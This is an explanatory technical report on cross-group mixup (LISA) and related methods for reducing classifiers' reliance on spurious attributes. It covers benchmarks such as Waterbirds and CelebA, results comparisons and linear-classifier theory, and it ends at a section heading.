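# Mixing Training Samples of the Same Class Across Spurious Groups: How It Reduces Shortcut Reliance and When It Fails

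## Shortcuts, groups and mixup

Cross-group mixing trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or comments into classes, on blends of two training samples. The samples belong to the same class but differ in a misleading property, such as the scenery behind an animal. Because the scenery varies in the blends while the class stays fixed, the scenery should become a less useful clue to the class.

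A shortcut attribute is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Researchers also call it a "spurious attribute", "domain" or "bias label". *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of its butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a fish, show the fisherman holding it. The paper also cites a more worrying case from medicine, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

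### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of the research on shortcuts uses a small artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The rest of each class appear on the opposite background.

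A group is all the samples that share both a class and a shortcut attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background predicts the class correctly in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. The counts below come from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The test accuracies are for a network trained in the ordinary way and come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

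| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

The dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds (*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025), so a difference of a point or two between methods deserves little weight.

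### Why ordinary training settles on the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training samples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The formula does not include groups. On Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, without learning anything about birds. Misclassifying the 56 waterbirds on land raises the average loss very little, since they are 1.2% of the images.

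A large network can do better than 95% on its training data because it can memorise the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network until it stopped improving, it classified every training image correctly. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. By then the training loss was close to zero, so further training would do little to shift the network from using the background to using the bird. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, ordinary training did much worse on the rare group. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

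Networks trained on Waterbirds learn what the birds look like, but they give the background too much weight in the final decision. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the dataset and tested it on birds against plain grey. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the worse of the two classes, compared with 73.8% on the worst group when the backgrounds were present. For a network trained without any minority images, the figures were 94% and 38.4%.

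None of this shows in the average. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

min over groups g of P(prediction = y | group g)

The network in the table has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% and an average accuracy of 97.3%. The usual way of computing the average on Waterbirds widens this gap. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so landbirds on land get almost three quarters of the weight. If the network misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would drop by less than one point. With equal weight for each group, the four accuracies in the table average 85.4%.

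Worst-group accuracy varies widely between studies, even for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Published values range from 6.7%, for a network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the training data, to about 75%. They depend on how long the researchers trained, how strongly they penalised large weights and how they chose the final model. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only when compared with ordinary training in the same study. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't capture every important kind of error. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This means that a larger share of their predictions of some class were false alarms, which could matter a good deal in medical diagnosis.

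Four other datasets come up again and again in this research:

- Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9, in red or green. In the version Yao and colleagues use, colour matches the class in 80% of training images, while random label flips leave the digit's shape right only 75% of the time, so colour is actually the better predictor in training.
- CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. The shortcut is gender: only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
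- CivilComments contains online comments, toxic or not. The shortcut is the mention of any of eight demographic identities, which gives 16 groups that overlap, since one comment can mention several.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" go with contradiction, and the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

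### Mixup, and what random pairs do

Mixup is a training method that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced for quite different reasons. It replaces the training samples with weighted averages of two samples and of their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The inputs xᵢ and xⱼ are a random pair from the training data, and each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The mixing ratio λ, a number between 0 and 1, is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1, every ratio is equally likely. When α is small, most ratios fall near 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly identical to one of the originals. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

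When mixup blends a picture of a gull on a lake with one of a woodpecker in a forest at λ = 0.7, each pixel is 70% gull picture and 30% woodpecker picture. The label becomes 0.7 waterbird and 0.3 landbird, and the loss is smallest when the network outputs those probabilities. Training on such blends pushes the network's predictions to change in a straight line between samples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mixup cut one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

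Zhang and colleagues also reported that blending only inputs with the same label did not bring these gains. They measured average error, not accuracy on rare groups, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from cross-group mixing, which also blends only within a class. It does suggest that if same-class blending helps against shortcuts, it does so through something other than mixup's usual smoothing.

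The difficulty with random pairs is visible in the gull and the woodpecker. The blend is 70% waterbird, and its background is also 70% water. Label and background have moved together, and this happens with any two majority samples. Write y = 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and b = 1 for water and 0 for land. In the majority groups y = b, so

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ = λbᵢ + (1 − λ)bⱼ = b̃

whatever the value of λ. About 90% of random pairs in Waterbirds consist of two majority samples. In 58% of all pairs both images come from the same majority group, and in 32% they come from opposite ones, like the gull and the woodpecker. Only 6% of pairs show the same class on different backgrounds.

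Across all pairs, mixing independently drawn samples leaves the correlation between class and background unchanged. Mixing multiplies their covariance and both variances by the same factor, the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², so the factor cancels in the correlation. In Waterbirds, the correlation is 0.87 both before and after mixing.

A worked example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows the same thing with a single input feature x. A quarter of the samples at x = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at x = 1. If every mixing ratio is equally likely, blends of opposite inputs have an average label of 1/2 + u/4, where u is the blended input, so the average still rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as u goes from −1 to 1. Here x could stand for the background, although the example is not about shortcuts.

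*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) pictures the four groups as the corners of a square, with background on the horizontal axis and class on the vertical axis. The majority groups form dense clusters at two opposite corners, and a few samples are scattered at the other two. Mixing across classes mostly fills the diagonal between the dense corners, where class and background change together. Mixing within a class fills the two horizontal sides, where the background changes but the class does not.

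Experimental results for random mixup are less clear-cut than the algebra. Yao and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 56.2% and on CelebA from 47.8% to 46.4%, but raised it on CivilComments from 56.0% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues, who gave the methods no information about the shortcut attribute, found that random mixup raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 77.5%. Averaged over their 12 datasets, though, it scored 60.0% and ordinary training 59.9%. Random mixup can help, perhaps because it limits memorisation, but it does not reliably reduce reliance on shortcuts. LISA, the method Yao and colleagues propose, restricts which pairs to blend.

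### The remedies that mixing competes with

Rebalancing gives every group equal weight by dropping majority samples until all groups are the same size, repeating minority samples, or multiplying each sample's loss by a factor that is larger for smaller groups. Once Waterbirds is balanced, the background no longer predicts the class, but balancing it by dropping samples leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

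GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains on whichever group is currently performing worst. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss at every step. The emphasis therefore shifts during training, whereas rebalancing fixes it in advance. GroupDRO needs a strong penalty on large network weights or early stopping, because a network that has memorised its training data has low loss on every group, which leaves no poorly performing group to emphasise.

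Just Train Twice does not need group labels on the training data. Liu and colleagues train one model briefly, then train a second on the same data with the samples the first got wrong repeated many times. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the repeated samples. The method still needs group labels on a small validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, which does not require group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

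Last-layer retraining is based on the finding that an ordinary network already recognises the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network's features fixed and replace its final linear classifier with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally large. This takes minutes, but it can only use information that reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

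On Waterbirds the four remedies end up fairly close together, even though their baselines differ:

| Remedy | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training, same study | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing (equal sampling of groups) | Training and validation | 88.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
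| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 86.7% | 72.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only, also used to fit the last layer | 92.9% | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

Equal sampling and GroupDRO do not always perform similarly. On MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while GroupDRO reached 77.7% (Sagawa et al.).

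## Choosing pairs with the same class and different attributes

Random pairing seldom puts together examples of the same class on different backgrounds, so LISA, a method by Yao and colleagues, selects such pairs deliberately. LISA stands for "learning invariant predictors with selective augmentation". An invariant predictor here is a model whose output for a given class stays the same when the shortcut attribute changes.

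Besides cross-group mixing, LISA has a second pairing rule, same-attribute mixing, which blends samples that share the attribute but differ in class. LISA used both rules on three of the four shortcut datasets in the 2022 paper, so most of its published scores do not measure cross-group mixing alone.

### One training step

LISA needs to know the class y and the shortcut attribute d of every training sample. A step of cross-group mixing goes as follows:

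1. Draw a batch of samples (xᵢ, yᵢ, dᵢ) from the training data.
2. For each sample, draw a random partner (xⱼ, yⱼ, dⱼ) from the whole training set, with the same class (yⱼ = yᵢ) and a different attribute (dⱼ ≠ dᵢ).
3. Draw one mixing ratio λ for the entire batch.
4. Blend the inputs of each pair in the ratio λ, as in mixup.
5. Keep the class label, which blending leaves unchanged because both samples have the same one.
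6. Compute the loss on the blends and update the network.

Apart from the choice of partner, this is ordinary mixup. The network and loss function stay the same, and unlike Just Train Twice, the method doesn't need a second training run. But the blends replace the original images, so the network rarely trains on an unmixed one. Yao and colleagues drew λ from Beta(2, 2), which makes even blends more likely, with 69% of ratios between 0.25 and 0.75 and only about 6% within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

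Step 2 gives a few images a lot of weight. In Waterbirds, the 1,057 waterbirds on water can be paired only with the 56 waterbirds on land, so in one pass through the data, each of those 56 images appears about 19 times as a partner and once as the original sample. Each of the 184 landbirds on water also appears about 19 times as a partner.

These counts assume that batches come from the whole training set, as in the published algorithm. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues instead drew a separate batch from each group at every training step, which largely balances the groups before any mixing.

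### One pair of waterbirds at three ratios

Take a picture of a gull over a lake and one of a mallard in a bamboo forest. Both birds are waterbirds, so the pair satisfies the rule. If λ is the gull picture's share of the blend, three possible ratios give the following:

| λ | Birds | Background | Class label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% gull, 75% mallard | 25% water, 75% land | Waterbird |
| 0.5 | 50% gull, 50% mallard | 50% water, 50% land | Waterbird |
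| 0.75 | 75% gull, 25% mallard | 75% water, 25% land | Waterbird |

At λ = 0.25, the blend looks like the mallard in its forest with a faint gull and lake laid over it. At λ = 0.75, the lake dominates. The correct output in both cases is "waterbird" with full confidence. A network that relied on the background would be less confident at λ = 0.25 than at λ = 0.75, so its loss would be higher at λ = 0.25.

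As the blend shifts from the gull to the mallard, the bird's species, pose and size change along with the background and the lighting. Nothing in the blend marks the background as the shortcut. The network has to keep its output constant across all these changes, and the most reliable thing the two pictures share is that each shows a waterbird.

Landbirds go through the same procedure. Because Beta(2, 2) is symmetric, a blend with 75% water is as likely as one with 25% water in either class. Over many batches, the amount of water therefore has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds, and the correlation between class and background falls to zero. Random mixup leaves this correlation unchanged. A model that used only the amount of water could do no better than by always predicting the more common class.

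A single batch can be far from balanced, because the same ratio λ applies to every pair. For example, if λ is 0.75 and the batch is drawn from the whole training set, nearly all waterbird blends will be 75% water and nearly all landbird blends 75% land, because most of the images drawn in step 1 are majority images. At λ = 0.25 the association is reversed, and the opposite associations cancel only over the course of training.

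According to Yao and colleagues, the rule removes the correlation provided that the two attribute values in a pair relate differently to the class. Two backgrounds, each typical of a different class, always meet this condition, but two of the eight identities in CivilComments may not. If mentions of both identities are associated with toxicity, blending a toxic comment about one with a toxic comment about the other yields a toxic example that still mentions only identities associated with toxicity.

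### Mixing different classes on the same background

Same-attribute mixing instead holds the background fixed while the label changes. One such pair is the gull over the lake and a woodpecker that the dataset's makers pasted onto a water scene. The background is water at every ratio, while the label is 25% waterbird at λ = 0.25, 50% at λ = 0.5, and 75% at λ = 0.75.

This weakens the shortcut because the background gives no information about where the label lies between 0 and 1. A model that used only the background would have to give the same answer for every such blend. Its best answer would be 50%, which gives a cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) of ln 2, or about 0.69, per blend. With ratios drawn from Beta(2, 2), a model that could tell how much of each bird was present could reach an average of about 0.58, but not zero, because the labels are mixtures. Cross-group mixing never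 mixes the labels, so a model that recognised the birds perfectly could reach zero.

Pairing images with the same class and different attributes helps, but so does the opposite rule of pairing images with the same attribute and different classes. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) cites this as an example of how obscure the mechanism was. In Waterbirds, both rules always pair a majority-group image with a minority-group image, because changing only the class or only the background switches between majority and minority groups. Minority images therefore make up half of the images in these pairs, although they are only 5% of the training data. *Selective Mixup* identifies such changes to the training distribution as an overlooked reason why choosing pairs helps, separate from the blending itself.

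Same-attribute mixing reuses the rarest images even more. When batches come from the whole training set, the 56 images of waterbirds on land must be paired with 3,498 images of landbirds on land, so each waterbird image is used about 62 times per pass.

### Choosing between the rules

For each batch, LISA chooses cross-group mixing with probability p_sel and same-attribute mixing otherwise. Yao and colleagues tuned this probability by cross-validation. They used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, and 1.0 for CivilComments, so LISA used only cross-group mixing on that dataset.

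They argue that cross-group mixing helps more when the attribute has many values, as with the eight identities in CivilComments, or when its correlation with the class is fairly weak, while same-attribute mixing helps when the correlation is strong. This is plausible, but the evidence from the four shortcut datasets is thin. CivilComments is the only one with more than two attribute values and also the only text dataset, so either difference could explain why its setting differs.

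On the three datasets where p_sel was 0.5, all standard tests of shortcut reliance, Yao and colleagues also ran each rule separately, with three runs per dataset. They concluded that both rules contributed to LISA's performance and that same-attribute mixing did slightly better than cross-group mixing. They attribute this to the strong correlation between attribute and class in these datasets. The paper shows the results as a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

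### Blending pixels, patches and text

Yao and colleagues averaged pixels on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, as in the example of the gull and the mallard. On CelebA they used CutMix because it had worked better than pixel averaging in other vision tasks. CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it into another, and the mixing ratio determines how much of the area comes from each image. A blend of a blond woman and a blond man shows part of one photograph beside part of the other, rather than two overlapping transparent faces. But the effect of CutMix on the attribute is less regular, because a rectangle containing only the wall behind the man's head adds little information about gender, whatever its area.

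In CelebA, the rule makes most of its difference in the blond class, where the training data contains 22,880 women and 1,387 men, or more than 16 women for every man available as a partner. Among people who aren't blond, the genders are already nearly balanced, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men.

Words do not have values that can be averaged like those of pixels. For CivilComments, the researchers used Manifold Mixup, which blends the numbers a network computes from its input. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, converts each comment into a vector h, and the method blends the vectors of two comments:

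h̃ = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ

The remaining layers then learn to classify h̃. A person can't read h̃ as a blended comment, so it is harder to check what happens to the shortcut than with a picture that is half lake and half forest. A vector halfway between those of a comment mentioning Muslims and one mentioning Christians may or may not represent a weaker mention of each.

### Results in 2022 and since

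Yao and colleagues used the same pre-trained networks for every method they compared. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, for the three image datasets and DistilBERT for CivilComments. They ran each method three times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across those runs. Upweighting is a form of rebalancing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
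|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 66.0% ± 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.8 | 73.3% ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 90.6% ± 1.1 | 89.2% ± 0.6 |
| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 87.2% ± 1.6 | 89.3% ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.0% ± 3.6 | 69.2% ± 0.9 | 70.0% ± 2.0 | 72.6% ± 0.1 |

LISA improved on ordinary training by 25.5 points on Waterbirds, 41.5 on CelebA and 16.6 on CivilComments. Upweighting achieved most of these gains without blending, including 24.3 of the 25.5 points on Waterbirds.

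The gaps between LISA and GroupDRO are smaller. LISA was 1.4 points behind on Waterbirds, 2.1 ahead on CelebA and 2.6 ahead on CivilComments. These differences are suggestive at best, because there were only three runs each and GroupDRO's standard deviations were one or two points. LISA's 4.7-point lead on Colored MNIST is more convincing, and its 73.3% there is close to the 75% ceiling that the random label flips impose.

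Like GroupDRO, LISA improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. The average fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 91.8% with LISA on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.4% on CelebA, and from 92.2% to 89.2% on CivilComments. GroupDRO's averages were within a percentage point of LISA's on all three datasets.

Yao and colleagues designed LISA partly as an alternative to methods that add a penalty to the loss so that a model behaves similarly across attribute values. They argued that a penalty that suits one dataset can do harm on another, and their results support this. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between attribute values, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA, higher than upweighting, but only 73.6% on Waterbirds, more than 14 points below upweighting. LISA had a higher worst-group accuracy than V-REx and the other methods of this kind on all four datasets.

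*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the same four worst-group accuracies for LISA as were reported in 2022, with identical standard deviations, so its table does not count as a replication. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) adds a medical dataset, the CheXpert chest X-rays, on which LISA's worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, slightly above GroupDRO's 74.5%.

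In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, LISA without attribute labels had the same scores as random mixup on all 12 datasets. One would expect this if LISA fell back on random pairs when it had no attribute to select by.

A harder test came from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, which changed what the minority group looked like between training and testing. In the altered Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl during training and all seabirds in the test. In the altered CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in the test. In Colored MNIST, the test images of one minority group were rotated by 90 degrees. The methods had correct group labels throughout, and the figures are again averages of three runs:

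| Altered dataset | GroupDRO, worst group | LISA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 65.9% ± 8.2 | 42.9% ± 10.0 |
| Waterbirds | 91.7% ± 0.3 | 79.1% ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | 59.8% ± 3.2 | 60.6% ± 1.1 |

LISA and GroupDRO were almost level on the original Waterbirds, but here LISA is more than 12 points behind. Blending the same few waterfowl into so many images may make the network depend on details of those birds that seabirds lack. This can't be the whole explanation, because GroupDRO also concentrates on the rare images and did much better. Both methods did badly on CelebA, so varying the gender in the training blends evidently did not protect the network against a change in some other feature of the rare group.

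### How much of the background remains

Worst-group accuracy measures the consequences of relying on a shortcut. Yao and colleagues also tried to measure the reliance more directly, by testing how accurately one can predict the attribute from the model's outputs. For Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background, the accuracy was 94.99% after ordinary training and 90.28% after LISA, so one could still usually predict the background after LISA.

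A lower score on this test could mean that a model relies less on the background, or only that it makes more mistakes about birds. The score for ordinary training, 94.99%, equals the share of Waterbirds training images in which class and background agree, which suggests that the test used images in the same proportions. If so, a model that ignored the background and recognised every bird would also score 94.99%, because the bird alone predicts the background that often. Mistakes about birds would lower that score, and LISA's lower average accuracy makes it hard to dismiss them as the reason for its lower score.

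Comparing images of the same class avoids this problem. Yao and colleagues measured how much the distribution of the model's predictions within each class differed between attribute values. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On Waterbirds it fell from 1.89 with ordinary training to 0.13 with LISA, and on Colored MNIST it fell from 6.29 to 0.57. This is better evidence that LISA's predictions depend less on the shortcut.

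The network's internal features changed less than its predictions. The same kind of comparison on the features for Waterbirds images gave 3.59 for ordinary training, 3.94 for random mixup and 1.91 for LISA. Although the two scales aren't directly comparable, a drop of about half in the features and more than nine tenths in the predictions suggests that the LISA network still represents the background but gives it much less weight in the final decision.

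## Why the shortcut loses its weight in a linear classifier

The last step of most image classifiers is linear. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If LISA mainly lowers the weight of the background, as the measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest, a linear classifier on its own should show the same effect. Its weights also have exact formulas. Yao and colleagues proved two theorems about such a classifier. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, then derived the weights for ordinary training, rebalancing and cross-group mixing.

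### Four groups at the corners of a parallelogram

The theory treats the features of each group as a Gaussian cloud around the group's mean. All four clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a group and how the features vary together. In Waterbirds terms, the model has two differences between means:

Δ_D = μ(waterbird, land) − μ(landbird, land) = μ(waterbird, water) − μ(landbird, water)

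Δ_C = μ(waterbird, land) − μ(waterbird, water) = μ(landbird, land) − μ(landbird, water)

Δ_D is the class difference, the change in the group mean when the bird changes within one domain (hence the D). Δ_C is the attribute difference, the change in the group mean when the background changes within one class. Changing the bird shifts the mean by the same vector on both backgrounds, so the four means form a parallelogram.

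The two classes are equally common, and each minority group makes up a share π₀ of all the data. A minority of 5% in each class therefore means π₀ = 0.025. The classifier computes wᵀx + w₀ and predicts "waterbird" if the result is above ½. Training minimises the average squared difference between this output and the label, which is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. Networks usually train on cross-entropy instead, but squared error has an exact solution:

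w = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

### The guarantee for LISA

Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues compares worst-group errors. Under its conditions, LISA has a lower worst-group error than both ordinary training and random mixup, up to a term that shrinks as the data grow:

E_LISA < min(E_ERM, E_mixup) + O_P(p log n / n + p / (π₀n))

Here n is the number of training samples, p is the number of features, and O_P means "of this order, up to a constant factor". The theorem holds for every value of p_sel, so it also covers cross-group mixing alone.

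Its conditions involve Δ̄, the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird in the training data, regardless of background. They also involve a number ξ, which measures how closely Δ̄ lines up with the class difference:

ξ = Δ_DᵀΣ⁻¹Δ̄ / (‖Δ_D‖ ‖Δ̄‖), where ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This norm expresses length in standard deviations of the noise. A small ξ means that the shortcut has pulled the training averages far away from the true class difference. Besides the Gaussian model with bounded means, the theorem requires that:

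- both classes and both attribute values each make up half of the data, and π₀ is below ¼
- ξ < min(‖Δ̄‖/‖Δ_D‖, ‖Δ_D‖/‖Δ̄‖) − Cπ₀, for some large enough constant C
- E[λ²] / max(Var(λ), ¼) ≥ ‖Δ̄‖² + ‖Δ̄‖ ‖Δ_D‖

The condition on λ is quite restrictive. For a symmetric mixing ratio between 0 and 1, the left side equals 1 + 4Var(λ), which is at most 2 and is 1.2 for the Beta(2, 2) distribution that LISA uses. So ‖Δ̄‖ can be at most about 1.1, meaning the average waterbird and the average landbird in the training data can be only about one standard deviation apart. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so LISA may well do better than ordinary training where they fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

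Theorem 2 extends the comparison to an attribute value that is absent from training, such as birds photographed in a desert. It assumes that the class difference and the noise are the same for this new value as in training, and adds conditions on where the new groups lie relative to the training groups.

### The three classifiers

The formulas of Welfert and colleagues do not need the conditions on ξ and λ. With unlimited data, the weights are:

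Ordinary training: w = ¼ (Σ + 2π₀(1 − 2π₀) Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼ Δ̄Δ̄ᵀ)⁻¹ Δ̄, where Δ̄ = Δ_D − (1 − 4π₀)Δ_C

Rebalancing: w = ¼ (Σ + ¼ Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼ Δ_DΔ_Dᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_D

Cross-group mixing: w = ¼ (2E[λ²] Σ + Var(λ) Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ + ¼ Δ_DΔ_Dᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_D

The vector at the end of each formula is the difference between the two class means. The ¼ in front of the bracket is the variance of a label that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The bracket contains three sources of variation in the features: noise within groups, changes of background within a class, and the distance between the classes.

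The distance between the classes changes only the length of w. Length has no effect on the predictions, because the intercept w₀ adjusts to it. Up to length, then, all three classifiers have the form

w ∝ (Σ + k Δ_CΔ_Cᵀ)⁻¹ × (difference between class means)

| Training | Difference between class means | k |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Δ_D − (1 − 4π₀)Δ_C | 2π₀(1 − 2π₀) |
| Rebalancing | Δ_D | ¼ |
| Cross-group mixing | Δ_D | Var(λ) / 2E[λ²] |

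The number k acts as a penalty on using the background. If the classifier gives the background some weight, its output changes with the background while the label stays the same, which increases the squared error. The penalty grows as the background varies more within each class, relative to the noise.

In ordinary training, a linear classifier learns the shortcut from the difference between the class means. When minority examples make up 5% of each class, 1 − 4π₀ is 0.9, so the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird includes 90% of the difference between water and land backgrounds.

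Cross-group mixing removes this part. Every blended waterbird combines one picture on land and one on water, and since λ is symmetric, its average value is ½. The mean of the blended waterbirds is therefore

½ μ(waterbird, land) + ½ μ(waterbird, water)

The mean of the blended landbirds has the same form. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the background and leaves only Δ_D, whatever the minority share. Rebalancing has the same effect on the class means, because it puts half of each class on land and half on water. Blending differs from rebalancing only through k.

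Random mixup leaves the correlation between class and background unchanged, and Yao and colleagues show that it produces the same classifier as ordinary training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) takes a different theoretical approach and also puts random mixup and ordinary training in the same category of methods with no built-in correction for shortcuts.

### A worked example

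The following example was calculated from these formulas for this report, assuming unlimited data and correct group labels. Suppose the network has a feature x₁ that is higher for waterbirds and a feature x₂ that is higher for land backgrounds. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1, Δ_D = (2, 0), Δ_C = (0, 2), and 5% of each class is in the minority group.

| Group | Share of data | Mean (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, cross-group mixing |
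|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 47.5% | (1, −1) | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 47.5% | (−1, 1) | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.5% | (1, 1) | 57.7% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 2.5% | (−1, −1) | 57.7% | 84.1% |

In ordinary training, the average waterbird is at (1, −0.9) and the average landbird at (−1, 0.9), so the difference between them is (2, −1.8). The penalty k is 0.0475, which shrinks the background entry from −1.8 to −1.8/1.19 = −1.51. The classifier therefore predicts "waterbird" when x₁ is greater than 0.76x₂. The average waterbird on land is only 0.19 standard deviations on the correct side of this line, so accuracy on this group is 57.7%. The average waterbird on water is 1.40 standard deviations on the correct side.

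After cross-group mixing, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever x₁ is positive. Every group mean is one standard deviation from the boundary, so accuracy is 84.1% in all four groups. Rebalancing gives the same classifier.

Accuracy rises by 26 points in the minority groups and falls by 8 in the majority groups. Because the majority groups are much larger, average accuracy on data like the training data falls from 90.2% to 84.1%. LISA's lower average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments fits this pattern. A classifier that ignores the background loses useful evidence about the class while the correlation holds.

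The minority group's share of each class matters a good deal for ordinary training. If that share were 20%, worst-group accuracy would be 72.4% instead of 57.7% with ordinary training, and still 84.1% with mixing and rebalancing.

### Why mixing and rebalancing tie

Welfert and colleagues prove two equivalences. One is that two forms of rebalancing, dropping majority samples and weighting the loss, produce the same classifier with unlimited data, because both minimise the plain average of the four groups' losses. This holds for any loss function, feature distribution and number of groups.

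The other equivalence is between rebalancing and cross-group mixing, and it needs the Gaussian model and an extra assumption:

Δ_CᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_D = 0

Under the assumption, the class difference and the attribute difference are orthogonal after allowing for the noise. The vector Σ⁻¹Δ_D gives the best weights for telling the birds apart when all the pictures have the same background. Because of the orthogonality, the average output with these weights does not change with the background, so the penalty k has no effect on them. Mixing and rebalancing both produce these weights, and their worst-group error is Φ(−‖Δ_D‖/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ordinary training has a higher worst-group error whenever the groups are unbalanced.

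The two differences can be orthogonal in this sense without being at right angles on a plot. In Welfert and colleagues' synthetic data, they meet at 135 degrees, but the noise is correlated in exactly the way the assumption requires.

Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues also cannot apply under this assumption. If Δ_C and Δ_D are orthogonal, ξ equals ‖Δ_D‖/‖Δ̄‖, but the theorem requires ξ to be smaller than that. No dataset can therefore satisfy the conditions of both theorems. In the worked example, the formulas show a large gain from mixing, but LISA's guarantee does not apply.

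### How the mixing ratio matters when the noise is correlated

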